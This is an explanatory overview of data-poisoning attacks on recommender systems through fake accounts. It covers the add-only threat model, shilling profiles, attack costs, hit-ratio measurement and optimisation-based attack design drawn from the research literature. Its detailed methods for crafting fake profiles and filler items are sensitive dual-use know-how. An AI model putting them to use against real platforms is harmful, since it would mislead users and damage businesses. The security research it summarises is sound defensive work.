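# Data poisoning through fake accounts: why attackers are assumed unable to alter real users' data

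## What recommenders learn from and what a poisoning attacker may change

A recommender system picks a short list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Online shops use recommenders for products, streaming services for films and songs, and social networks for posts. Most recommenders learn from what users did before. Each recorded click, purchase, view or rating is an interaction, and the stored interactions are the system's training data. Anyone who can open an account can therefore add to this data, and some people do so in bad faith.

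Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by tampering with its training data. Researchers have studied the poisoning of recommenders since at least 2004, and they usually assume an add-only attacker, who controls fake accounts and can give them any interactions but cannot alter real users' data.

### The user-item matrix

Researchers usually write the training data as a user-item matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The small example below is for an imaginary shop where customers rate goods from 1 to 5. A 0 means the customer has not rated the item.

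| | Tent | Stove | Novel | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Real matrices are far larger and nearly empty. MovieLens 100K, a public set of film ratings used for experiments in many attack papers, has 943 users and 1,682 films. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018) report in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* that 93.67% of its cells are blank, compared with 99.91% for a set of Amazon video ratings.

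Ratings are explicit feedback, in which users state their opinions. Platforms also collect implicit feedback, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) takes to include purchases, browsing, searches and mouse movements. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky) points out that implicit feedback contains little evidence of what people dislike. A 0 in this data means only that the platform recorded no action, and a fake account consists of clicks or purchases without scores.

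### How other people's rows become one person's list

Collaborative filtering recommends items to one person based on what other people did. The term comes from the developers of Tapestry, an early system that relied on the stated opinions of a close-knit community such as an office workgroup. *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, 2001) notes that a recommender for a large community cannot depend on its members knowing one another. Fake accounts can therefore influence recommendations, because the system uses the opinions of strangers whom nobody has vouched for.

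One version of the method looks for users with similar histories and recommends what they liked. The version that Sarwar and colleagues proposed compares items instead. Suppose the shop has room to show Dev one more product, either the stove or the lamp. The system treats each item's column as a vector and measures the similarity of two items by the cosine of the angle between their columns:

sim(i, j) = (i · j) / (‖i‖ ‖j‖)

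When ratings are never negative, the cosine is 0 if no user rated both items, and it approaches 1 as the two columns become proportional. The tent and the stove have a similarity of 0.44 because Ana rated both. The stove and the novel have a similarity of 0.40 because Ben rated both, and the lamp and the novel have a similarity of 0.85 because Carla did. The lamp and the tent have a similarity of 0.

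To predict Dev's rating of an item, the system averages the ratings he has already given, weighting each by how similar the rated item is to the new one. For the stove this gives (0.44 × 5 + 0.40 × 1) / (0.44 + 0.40), or about 3.1. The lamp resembles only the novel, which Dev rated 1, so its predicted rating is 1.0. The system therefore shows Dev the stove. Both of his ratings were used in the calculation, but the similarities that weighted them came from the ratings of Ana, Ben and Carla.

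Matrix factorisation reaches the same kind of prediction by another route. As Koren and colleagues describe it, the system assigns each user u a vector of numbers p_u and each item i a vector q_i of equal length, often 20 to 100 numbers, and takes the dot product q_i · p_u as its estimate of the rating r_ui. It finds the vectors by minimising, over all known ratings,

Σ [ (r_ui − q_i · p_u)² + λ(‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖²) ]

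The squared difference penalises wrong estimates. The λ term keeps the numbers small so that the model does not merely memorise the ratings it has. No one decides in advance what each number represents. With films, one number may track how serious a film is; in the example shop, one might separate camping gear from books.

The same item vector q_i enters the prediction for every user. A rating from a fake account adds a term to the sum and changes the rated item's vector, which shifts predictions even for users who have no connection to that account. Koren and colleagues mention in passing that users might try to tilt the ratings of certain items, and suggest giving less weight to ratings that deserve less confidence.

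### What attackers want

The literature is mostly about promotion, where the attacker tries to get a target item into as many users' recommendation lists as possible. Demotion is the reverse. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) uses the older names for these, push attacks and nuke attacks, and adds a third goal, random vandalism, in which the attacker mixes pushing and nuking to make the recommendations as wrong as possible, until users stop trusting the system. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls this last goal system degradation and attributes it to competitors of the platform, whereas individual vendors typically carry out promotion and demotion.

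Many papers treat demotion as a special case of promotion, since an attacker can demote an item by promoting others past it. Fang and colleagues take this approach, and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) does too. This is right in principle, but results on promotion do not automatically carry over to demotion with the same number of fake accounts. An item at the top of a twenty-item list drops out only after twenty others have overtaken it, while promotion requires moving just one item.

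An attack meant to degrade recommendations in general has no target item, so researchers measure its effect by the fall in ordinary accuracy scores, such as the share of recommended items that the user turns out to like.

### Writing and reading

In machine learning generally, poisoning covers more than adding data. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, a paper on classifiers, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) let the attacker modify, delete or insert training examples. Their defence, bagging, trains many models on random subsamples of the data and takes a majority vote, and they derive how many poisoned examples the vote is guaranteed to withstand. With 10,000 training examples, subsamples of 100, and a gap of 0.5 between the probabilities of the two leading labels, their formulas give 28 modified examples, 40 inserted ones or 69 deleted ones. Modification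 is the strongest of the three per example, at least against this defence, as one would expect, since it removes a true example and adds a false one in a single step.

In a recommender's matrix, inserting means adding rows, which an attacker does by opening accounts. Altering means changing an entry in a genuine user's row, such as turning Dev's 1 for the novel into a 5. Deleting means resetting such an entry to 0 or removing the row. An add-only attacker cannot fill in a cell that Ana left blank, even though this would add an interaction to the matrix, because the cell is in Ana's row. The same restriction prevents the attacker from changing a rating she gave.

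All of this concerns write access. Papers vary widely in how much read access they assume, meaning what the attacker knows. Fang and colleagues distinguish a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the recommendation algorithm and its parameters, from a grey-box setting (the algorithm but not the parameters) and a black-box setting (neither). An attacker may also know all of the genuine users' ratings or only some of them. Huang and colleagues tested this on MovieLens 1M, a larger set of film ratings, and their attack worked almost as well when the attacker knew only 30% of the ratings. With fake users at 5%, it put a randomly chosen film into the lists of 0.92% of genuine users, compared with 0.99% when the attacker knew every rating.

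Papers differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor the full training data and can create accounts amounting to at most 0.1% of the user base. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who knows every genuine rating, the algorithm and all its parameters, because its defence is meant to hold against any attacker who can only add users. In both papers, the attacker can add new users with whatever interactions they choose but cannot change existing users' data.

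### The add-only attacker, formally

*PORE* also contains an exact statement of the limit. Let M be the clean matrix, U the set of genuine users, I the set of items, and R the set of permitted ratings, including 0 for "not rated". Let V be the set of fake users, of whom there are at most e. The poisoned matrices M′ that an attacker can bring about are then

A recommender learns from a matrix M, in which M(u,i) is user u's rating of item i. A poisoning attacker may add up to e fake accounts and choose their ratings, but may not change the ratings of real users. If U is the set of real users, V the set of fake accounts, I the set of items and R the set of allowed entries, then the attacker can produce any matrix in L(M, e) = { M′ : M′(u,i) = M(u,i) and M′(v,i) ∈ R, for all u ∈ U, v ∈ V, i ∈ I }, where |V| ≤ e.

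The equality keeps the genuine part of the matrix unchanged, including its blank cells. The condition on M′(v,i) requires only that each entry in the fake rows be a rating the platform accepts. In the toy shop, the attacker can fill one fake row across four items in any of 6⁴ = 1,296 ways but cannot change the sixteen original cells.

The table shows two possible changes, to be taken one at a time.

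| | Tent | Stove | Novel | Lamp | Under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 → 5 | Forbidden: Ana is a genuine user |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | No change |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | No change |
| Dev | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Fake account | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Allowed if e is at least 1 |

Start with the allowed change. The fake account rates the tent and the lamp 5 each, and the similarity of these two items goes from 0 to 0.57. Dev likes the tent, so his predicted rating for the lamp climbs from 1.0 to 4.1, while the stove slips from 3.1 to 2.9. The shop now shows Dev the lamp. Ana, who would have seen the novel, gets the lamp too. Nobody has edited a single rating of theirs. (One fake account to four genuine users is an absurdly high proportion, so the size of the effect is no guide to real platforms. The mechanism is the same.)

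If the attacker instead makes the forbidden change, entering a 5 for the lamp in Ana's blank cell without adding the fake row, Dev's predicted rating for the lamp rises to 4.2. The two changes have nearly the same effect on Dev, but the definition treats them differently because it depends on whose row the attacker writes in, not on how much damage follows.

Jia and colleagues allow each fake user to rate every item in the catalogue. On MovieLens 100K, that would mean 1,682 ratings from one account, equal to 1.7% of all genuine ratings. They concede that a platform could easily spot such accounts. But Fang and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, let a fake user rate only the target item and at most n others, called filler items. In all of these papers, the attacker leaves genuine users' ratings unchanged.

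### Tampering at training time and at recommendation time

A recommender first learns general patterns from the matrix, such as the similarities between items. Later it applies them to one user's history to produce that user's recommendations. An attacker can interfere at either stage.

Poisoning with fake accounts changes the similarities or the item vectors, and through them the recommendation lists of many people at once. It is usually contrasted with profile pollution, in which the attacker inserts or replaces interactions in a genuine user's own history. In machine-learning terms, Fang and colleagues say that poisoning happens at "training time" and profile pollution at "testing time". In the toy shop, suppose an attacker changes Dev's rating of the novel from 1 to 5 while the original similarities stay fixed. Dev's predicted ratings for the lamp and the stove both rise from 1.0 to 5.0,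 and nobody else's predictions change.

The contrast is useful, but it conflates whose record the attacker changes with when the change takes effect. Because platforms retrain their models, a false interaction planted in Dev's history to steer his own list this week can enter the training data next week and affect everyone's recommendations from then on. It is then data poisoning through a genuine user's record, which the add-only definition excludes. A reader therefore cannot tell from the words "training time" alone whether genuine rows are safe.

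### The hit ratio

Studies of promotion nearly all report the same measure. The hit ratio of a target item t, for lists of length N, is

HR@N = (genuine users whose top-N list contains t) / (all genuine users in the evaluation).

The hit ratio excludes fake accounts from both the numerator and the denominator, because otherwise an attacker could raise it by getting items recommended to their own accounts. In the toy shop, with lists of one item, the lamp starts with a hit ratio of 0. After the fake row is added, Dev and Ana see the lamp but Ben and Carla do not, so the hit ratio is 2/4, or 50%. Studies can differ in which users they count in the denominator. Mao and colleagues, for example, target a designated group of users and measure success within that group.

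Fang and colleagues report that fake users equal to 1% of the normal users raised an unpopular video's hit ratio, the share of genuine users with the video in their top ten, from 0.01% to 5.76%. That is a large effect, but the reported increase of around 580 times is so high largely because the starting value was tiny. Hit ratios also depend on list length. On MovieLens 100K, with fake users at 3%, the same attack put the target film in the lists of 0.24% of genuine users when each list held one film and 2.43% when it held twenty, so hit ratios from two studies are comparable only if both use the same list length.

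## Why attackers are assumed to control fake accounts only

The add-only limit began as a decision about scope. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, considered only attackers who add new users and those users' ratings. They acknowledged that an attacker might also crack passwords, hack the system or bribe someone, but placed all of this outside the paper's scope without saying why. Later authors kept the limit, for which there are four main arguments. First, anyone can register, whereas a stolen login gives access to only one person's record. Second, opening an account usually costs less than stealing one, though this argument has the least evidence behind it. Third, the limit separates flaws in the learning algorithm from flaws in account security. Fourth, using the same limit across papers makes attacks comparable.

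### The shilling papers of 2004 to 2007

A shill poses as a satisfied customer to win over others. Lam and Riedl belonged to GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group that operated the film recommender MovieLens, and they worried that their system might already be under attack. They mentioned Sony Pictures, which admitted in 2001 that it had advertised films with quotes from invented critics, and eBay members who bought good feedback from other members. The eBay case fits their model badly because members who sell feedback are genuine users writing in their own records, which is closer to the bribery that Lam and Riedl left out.

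In the experiments, the attacker could not see the ratings matrix but knew some broad statistics. The attacker added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts to the data of 7,463 MovieLens users. Each account gave 22 target films the highest or lowest possible score and rated every other film in the catalogue. The simpler accounts, called RandomBots, drew these other ratings from a normal distribution around the overall average of 3.6. AverageBots drew them from a distribution around each film's average, which MovieLens displayed publicly. No attack increased the recommender's average prediction error by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably have missed the attacks.

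Another group, O'Mahony and colleagues, defined robustness more broadly in *Collaborative Recommendation* (2004), as the ability to make recommendations despite noisy ratings, whether or not the noise is intentional. Such noise can occur in any row of the matrix, including a genuine user's. But the group's experiments that Lam and Riedl describe injected shill users, so in practice the attacker was already limited to adding fake users.

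In a 2005 workshop paper, *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues at DePaul University observed that an attacker can add whole user profiles to the matrix but can only add entries to an item's profile. In the toy shop, the lamp's column keeps its four old entries and gains one at the bottom.

This difference matters for item-based recommenders, which compare columns. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, illustrates it with an imaginary author, Eve, who wants to promote her book but can't control other people's ratings. Simple attacks that work on a user-based recommender tend to fail here because the existing ratings in each column outweigh the fake ones. Eve does better if her fake accounts give top ratings to her book and to books that a certain group already likes,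 such as Harry Potter fans. The columns for those books and hers become more alike, so the system recommends her book to that group. The fake row linked the tent and the lamp in the same way.

The DePaul researchers called the attacker's invented customers "fictitious user identities", and "profile injection" came into use alongside "shilling" as a name for the attack. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), by the same group, uses the newer name and reports from simulations that user-based and item-based methods are both highly vulnerable to particular attacks of this kind. The name implies that the attacker only adds profiles, since injecting new ones leaves existing ones unchanged.

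### Anyone can register, but a login opens one record

Burke and colleagues point out that a recommender is supposed to let strangers change how it behaves, because it learns from what the public chooses. In most information systems, such a change by a stranger would be an attack. A recommender's operator can make registration harder, but this also discourages honest newcomers whose ratings the system needs.

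To write to a real user's record, an attacker must impersonate that user, which no platform intends to allow. An attacker who only adds fake accounts needs just the permissions that every customer has, and uses them to submit false data. This is the best reason to assume that attackers control only fake accounts, because it follows from how the systems work and does not depend on prices or the attacker's skill.

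But attackers can sometimes get around a rule about who may write in a record. According to Fang and colleagues, Xing and colleagues showed that attackers could add to users' histories on YouTube, Amazon and Google search through cross-site request forgery. In this technique, a web page that someone visits makes their browser send requests to another site where they are logged in. The false interactions then appear in that person's history, without anyone having stolen a password. Fang and colleagues consider the method hard to use on a large scale.

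Some attackers do not need an account. Association-rule recommenders suggest items that often occur together in people's histories, and Fang and colleagues note that some of these systems count visits from unregistered visitors too. An attacker can add data to such a system without registering, so limiting the number of fake accounts does not limit the size of the attack.

Genuine users can also enter misleading data. In 2008, many players of the video game Spore filled its product page with complaints about its copy-protection software. They were real people with real accounts, and it is debatable whether their ratings were "false". A clearer case is an attacker who pays existing members to change their ratings. The attacker doesn't open or break into any accounts, but entries in genuine users' rows still change, which the formal definition rules out.

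### The price of an account and the price of a takeover

One argument for this assumption is that a sensible attacker would open new accounts because stealing existing ones is harder. This is plausible because registration may require little more than a form and a phone number, while a takeover requires a password or a flaw in the site's security, and the owner may notice and complain.

Early researchers did consider cost, but mainly the cost of fake accounts. For Lam and Riedl, cost included the number of new users and ratings, the effort of gathering information, and obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Mobasher and colleagues distinguished the cost of knowledge from the cost of execution, and argued that execution still matters when attacks are automated, because a site can limit how fast anyone builds a profile. In *Attacking Recommender Systems*,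 Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007) examined the cost of attacks and measured their size in ratings.

None of this shows how the price of a fake account compares with that of a stolen one. Lam and Riedl left takeovers out, so they gave no price for stolen accounts. Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues justify their caps on fake accounts by the attacker's limited resources, but their threat models don't quantify those resources. A proper test would need current prices for accounts that have passed a platform's phone or identity checks, along with the cost and frequency of takeovers on the same platform. Without these figures, the cost argument remains a reasonable assumption.

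Even with both prices, one would need to know what each account achieves. Burke and colleagues suggest a way of measuring this. They define the attacker's expected utility as

E(u) = Σ w_k P(k),

where k runs over the possible recommendation outcomes, w_k is the value of an outcome to the attacker, and P(k) is its probability. The payoff of an attack is the expected utility after it minus the expected utility before it. The attack is worthwhile if the payoff exceeds the cost.

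Lam and Riedl's results allow a rough estimate of a fake account's value to an attacker, if every extra place for a target film in someone's top 40 is worth the same. Before the attack, the average list contained 0.57 target films under the user-based method and 0.24 under the item-based method. With 100 AverageBots promoting the films, these numbers rose by 1,918% and 117%. Across 7,463 users, that is roughly 800 extra places per fake account under the user-based method and 20 under the item-based method. The same account is therefore worth about forty times as much to someone attacking the user-based recommender, who may profit at a price too high for someone attacking the item-based one.

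The comparison with takeovers works similarly. Let c_F be the cost of a fake account and c_T the cost of a compromised one, and let g_F and g_T be the extra list places that each brings. If the effects of several accounts simply add up, fake accounts are the better buy when

c_T / c_F > g_T / g_F.

If a takeover costs ten times as much as a new account, fake accounts are the better choice when a compromised account brings three times as many places as a fake one, but not when it brings twenty times as many. The cost argument accounts only for the difference in cost, not the difference in places gained.

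It also assumes that the attacker starts with no stolen accounts. Someone who has already taken over accounts, for example to steal stored card details, can also use them to rate a product. For this attacker, c_T is close to zero, even if taking over the accounts was expensive.

Opening fake accounts can require some of the same resources as taking over real ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use compromised machines to register and maintain fake accounts, because a platform may become suspicious if many accounts share an internet address. They cite a finding by Thomas and colleagues that half of the compromised machines under an attacker's control maintained fewer than ten fake accounts on social networks. An attacker who needs many such machines has to break into them or pay someone who has. If a machine's owner is logged in to the platform, the attacker may also be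 able to access the owner's real data from that machine.

### Separating the algorithm from account security

An attacker who has stolen the operator's password can change any system's recommendations, no matter how good its learning algorithm is. Researchers would therefore learn little about the algorithm from an experiment that allowed break-ins. By ruling them out, researchers can study how much outsiders can influence the algorithm through ordinary use.

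The difference between 800 and 20 extra places is an example. Lam and Riedl used the same kind and number of fake accounts against both methods, on the same film ratings, so the difference comes from how the methods use the data. They also found an effect that studying passwords would not have revealed. When 100 RandomBots gave the target films the lowest score under the item-based method, the number of target films in people's lists rose by 333%. They were unsure why, although in small examples they saw that an attack that demotes an item for some users can promote it for others.

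The weakness of this argument is that fake accounts are also a failure of account security. A platform that lets one person register a hundred times has not checked who its users are. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack and have developed methods to detect it from internet addresses and other signs. An experiment that begins with a fixed number of fake accounts in the matrix assumes they have passed such checks. It therefore separates the algorithm from the protection of genuine records, but assumes that another part of account security, the detection of fake accounts, has failed.

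Some studies do include a check for fake accounts. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise fake users from their ratings and removed the suspects before making recommendations. It missed between 20% and 50% of the fake users and wrongly flagged a small share of normal ones, and the attack still worked. Huang and colleagues tried a different detector, which missed about 30% of the fake users that their own attack had produced. Both studies give results with and without the detector, so its effect can be measured. But both detectors use only ratings, whereas a real platform can also examine how and where an account was opened.

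The limit also makes cleanup easier. Burke and colleagues note that an operator who has traced an attack to certain profiles can delete them. This works well for fake accounts, which contain nothing the recommender needs. But if the attacker has inserted clicks into Dev's history, deleting his whole record also removes the data on his real purchases. The operator has to work out which interactions are his, and a method that is good at finding fake accounts may not help much with that.

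### A shared limit does not mean an equal budget

If one study let the attacker edit genuine ratings and another did not, a difference in their results might reflect the permissions rather than the quality of the attacks. Setting the same limit for every attack removes this problem and works well within a single study. Fang and colleagues gave several attacks the same number of fake users and let each fake user rate the same number of items. On MovieLens 100K, with fake users at 3% of normal users, their own attack put a randomly chosen film into the top ten of 1.34% of normal users. The random and average attacks, adapted from those of Lam and Riedl, both reached 0.38%, compared with 0.22% without an attack. On the much sparser Amazon video data, the relative gap was far smaller, with 18.28% for the new attack and 14.72% for the average attack.

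The shared "add-only" limit is less helpful for comparing studies, because it doesn't restrict how much an attacker may add. Researchers usually state the size of an attack as a share of users. Lam and Riedl's largest attack used 100 fake accounts, equal to 1.3% of the number of genuine users. But each fake account rated all 3,404 films, while genuine users had rated 134 on average. In total, the fake accounts added 340,400 ratings, equal to 34% of the number of genuine ratings.

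In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, a 3% attack on MovieLens 100K meant about 28 accounts with at most 11 ratings each. Together they added about 308 ratings, or 0.3% of the genuine total. This attack was more than twice as large as Lam and Riedl's by share of accounts, but about a hundredth of the size by share of ratings. This is a reason to measure attacks in ratings, as Hurley and colleagues do, although a count of ratings alone would not show how many accounts the attacker had to register.

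Fang and colleagues cut the random and average attacks to ten other items per account. This made the comparison fair in budget, but they were no longer testing the original attacks. Lam and Riedl had made their accounts rate every film because the recommenders they attacked gave little weight to a similarity based on few shared items. How much the change matters depends on the recommender. Mobasher and colleagues report that the average attack can work just as well against a user-based method when each account rates only a small subset of the items.

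### Strict about writing, generous about reading

Later authors agree that genuine rows stay unchanged, but they differ on almost everything else.

| Study | Number of fake accounts | Items each account may rate | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl | 25, 50 or 100 | All | Broad statistics, such as average ratings |
| Fang and colleagues | At most m | The target and up to n others | All ratings and, in the main setting, the algorithm and its parameters |
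| Huang and colleagues | At most m | The target and up to n others | All or some ratings; in some tests, the design of the neural network |
| Jia and colleagues, *PORE* | At most e | All | All ratings, the algorithm and its parameters |

The two caps in Fang and colleagues' model have different justifications. They limit the number of accounts because attackers have limited resources, although they add that the number "could still be large". They limit the items per account because most people rate few things and an account with thousands of ratings would stand out. Huang and colleagues give the same reasons. In both papers the attacker chooses the fake users' ratings to maximise the target item's hit ratio, subject to

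‖r_v‖₀ ≤ n + 1 for every fake user v,

where r_v is the row of ratings given by v and ‖r_v‖₀ is the number of items that v has rated. The extra 1 is for the target item. No condition in the problem forbids changes to genuine ratings. The authors do not need one, because the attacker chooses only the entries in the fake rows.

Jia and colleagues limit only the number of fake accounts, because their guarantee has to cover conspicuous accounts too. Their e is the number of fake accounts their proof covers, not an estimate of how many an attacker can obtain.

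Most of these papers are generous in what they assume an attacker can read. Fang and colleagues say that the ratings matrix is usually public, and Huang and colleagues give Amazon and Yelp as examples of sites where an attacker could collect ratings with a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically. This assumption is fair for published reviews, though crawling a large site takes time and the operator may block it. It is much less convincing for implicit feedback, because shops do not normally publish what each customer has clicked on or bought, and a stranger cannot collect those records by visiting product pages.

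The early studies show that an attacker needs less access than altering real users' data would require. Mobasher and colleagues list attacks that need very different amounts of information. One copies real users' entire profiles and adds a high rating for the target item. They consider it the least practical because the attacker must first obtain those profiles. The average attack needs the average rating of each item it uses. The bandwagon attack pairs the target with bestsellers, which anyone can identify from outside the platform. In all of these attacks, the attacker adds ratings only to fake profiles. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, likewise found that attacks could succeed when the attacker knew little about the ratings.

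If an attack works only when the attacker knows every rating, its success may overstate the danger to a real platform. Assuming the same knowledge makes a test of a defence stricter, because a defence that works against an attacker who knows everything also works against one who knows less, provided that both can write the same data.

Unlike public ratings, a private model's parameters are hidden from outsiders. An attacker who has them may have broken into the platform or be working with an employee, and might well be able to edit Ana's ratings too. The attacker in *PORE* can read everything but write only through new accounts. This makes sense as a worst case among add-only attackers, but it is a rather odd description of an intruder.

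## How attacks are designed when real users' data cannot be touched

An attacker who controls only fake accounts has to choose their data so that the recommender, after training on both real and fake accounts' data, shows the target item to as many real users as possible. Early shilling researchers used simple rules to generate the fake data. Later researchers have mostly treated the task as an optimisation problem, and some recent attacks are designed to work with very few accounts or little knowledge of the system.

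### The two-level problem

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, write the problem as one optimisation inside another. In terms of the hit ratio, it looks like this:

- Outer level: choose the fake rows F, at most m of them with up to n filler items each, to maximise HR@N(t, θ*)
- Inner level: θ* = argmin_θ [ L(M, θ) + L(F, θ) ]

M is the matrix of genuine ratings, L is the training loss, and θ is everything the model learns (in matrix factorisation, all the user and item vectors). The inner level is the platform's retraining, which the attacker does not control but whose result the attacker has to predict. The genuine ratings are fixed inputs to this retraining.

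The choices are discrete, which is one reason the problem is hard. An account either clicks on an item or doesn't, and a star rating is a whole number, so the attacker cannot improve a fake row by small, smooth steps. Trying every possibility is hopeless. Xie and colleagues put the number of candidates at up to the number of items raised to the power of all the fake interactions. In their experiment on MovieLens 1M, with 3,232 films and 60 fake accounts of 38 interactions each, that is a number with about 8,000 digits. (The formula counts the same films in a different order as a new candidate, but more than 5,000 digits remain without the duplicates.)

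The other difficulty is that scoring a set of fake rows exactly requires training a recommender on it and counting the hits. The attacker would have to repeat this for each new set. The review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) distinguishes two ways of handling this. In a single-level attack, the attacker treats the model's parameters as fixed while choosing the fake rows. In a bi-level attack, the attacker updates the model and the fake rows together, which accounts for retraining but needs far more computing.

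### How a fake rating reaches a genuine user

A small example shows how much a few fake rows can move a genuine user's predicted rating. Suppose a matrix-factorisation model gives each user and each item a single number instead of a vector. Hold the users' numbers fixed and set λ, which keeps the numbers small, to 1. The item factor that minimises the training loss is then

q = Σ p·r / (Σ p² + 1),

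where the sums run over everyone who has rated the item, p is the rater's factor and r is the rating.

Four genuine users with p = 1 have each given an item a rating of 2. The item's factor is 8/5 = 1.6, so the predicted rating for a fifth genuine user with p = 1, who has not rated it, is also 1.6. Six fake accounts with p = 1 then each give the item a rating of 5. The factor becomes (8 + 30)/(10 + 1) = 38/11, or about 3.45, which raises the fifth user's predicted rating to the same value without changing any genuine user's data.

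Filler items matter because a real system works out a fake account's p from all the items the account has rated. If the six accounts had p = 0, their ratings would drop out of both sums and the item's factor would stay at 1.6. If they had p = −1, the factor would fall to (8 − 30)/11 = −2, and the fifth user would be less likely to see the item than before, despite the six top ratings. The attacker therefore needs filler items that give the fake accounts the tastes of the target users.

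Holding the users' factors fixed is a simplification, since a platform recalculates them along with the item factors when it retrains. The four people who rated the item 2 would probably end up with smaller factors, because the model still has to fit their 2s. The fifth user's factor depends on other items, so that user's higher prediction is more likely to remain.

Fake accounts have less effect on an item that more genuine users have rated. If 400 genuine users had given the item a 2, instead of only four users, the same six accounts would move the factor only from 2.00 to 2.04. Unpopular items are therefore easier to move, but they start much further from users' recommendation lists. In one attack that Xie and colleagues tested, unpopular films gained proportionally more than popular ones but reached far fewer additional users. The share of users who saw at least one of five target films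 rose from 0.26% to 0.49% when the films were unpopular, and from 8.7% to 11.1% when they were popular.

### Profiles made by rule

Early attackers chose filler items by rule of thumb. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*. Besides the target item, a fake profile may contain "selected" items, which are the same in every fake profile, and filler items in a narrower sense, which vary so that the accounts do not look alike. All other items stay blank. The classic profiles differ mainly in how they use these two groups.

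| Profile | Selected items | Other filler items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random items, with scores around the overall average |
| Average | None | Random items, with scores around each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | Bestsellers, rated highly | Random items |
| Segment | Items that a chosen group likes, rated highly | Random items |

The toy shop shows how much the choice of paired item matters. The earlier fake row, which paired the lamp with the tent, is a small segment profile aimed at campers, and it succeeded. A bandwagon attacker would instead pair the lamp with the novel, because three of the four customers have rated it. This would not help promote the lamp. The lamp's similarity to the novel would fall from 0.85 to 0.76, its similarity to the tent would stay at 0, and Dev's predicted rating for it would remain 1.0 because he disliked the novel.

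Such rules are weak because they ignore the particular model and data under attack. On MovieLens 1M, Xie and colleagues found that 60 random profiles raised the share of users who saw any of five target films from 6.14% to only 6.20%, and 60 built partly from popular films raised it to 6.30%. An attack that optimised the profiles raised it to 7.43%.

### Gradients in place of trial and error

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, replaced the rules with calculation. Their attack on matrix factorisation starts from the hit-ratio problem, which they note is NP-hard in general, meaning no known efficient method always finds the best answer. They make it manageable with a series of approximations.

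They build the fake accounts one at a time, adding each to the data before starting on the next. They let ratings take any value between 0 and the maximum, so that small changes become possible. They also replace the hit ratio, which jumps whenever the target enters a list, with a smooth penalty. For each genuine user u and each item i in that user's current top-N list, the penalty is

g(r̂_ui − r̂_ut), with g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/b)),

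where r̂_ui and r̂_ut are the predicted ratings of the listed item and the target. With their setting of b = 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 when the listed item leads the target by 0.05 points and 0.01 when it trails by the same amount. A second penalty on the size of the fake ratings pushes most of them towards zero, which leaves a short list of useful filler items.

The attacker then needs to know how retraining would respond to a small change in a fake rating. At the end of training, the derivative of the training loss with respect to every vector is zero. Fang and colleagues assume that this remains true after a tiny change, and solve for the movement of the item's vector:

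∂q_i/∂w_vi = (λ·Id + Σ p_u p_uᵀ + p_v p_vᵀ)⁻¹ p_v

Here w_vi is the rating that fake account v gives to item i, Id is the identity matrix, and the sum covers the other users who have rated the item. With a single factor, the derivative is an ordinary fraction. In the example above, each extra point from the first fake account would raise the item's factor by 1/(1 + 4 + 1), or one-sixth. Like the example, the calculation treats genuine users' vectors as fixed. The attacker can follow these derivatives to improve a fake row step by step without training a new model for every candidate.

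After the optimisation, the attacker keeps the n items with the largest computed ratings as filler items and discards the ratings themselves. The fake account gives the target item the top score and gives each filler item a random score drawn around that item's average among genuine users, so that the account looks ordinary.

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, trained a surrogate model and traced the effect of the fake data back through every training step, which gives the exact derivative for that model. The attacker has to store the parameters from every step, so memory use grows with the number of parameters times the number of steps. For 100 million users and items with 64 numbers each and 100 training steps, that would be 640 billion numbers. Tang and colleagues consider the exact method impractical for large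 models with long training and offer two approximations.

### Aiming at influential users

Fang and colleagues also asked which genuine users an attacker should aim at. To find out, they used influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were missing. For a rating in the data, the estimated effect of removing it on another user's predicted rating of the target is

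Φ ≈ (1/|E|) · ∇r̂ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ,

where |E| is the number of ratings. Read from right to left, ∇ℓ is the pull that the removed rating exerted on the model's parameters, H⁻¹ converts this pull into a movement of the parameters, and ∇r̂ converts the movement into a change in the prediction. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place.

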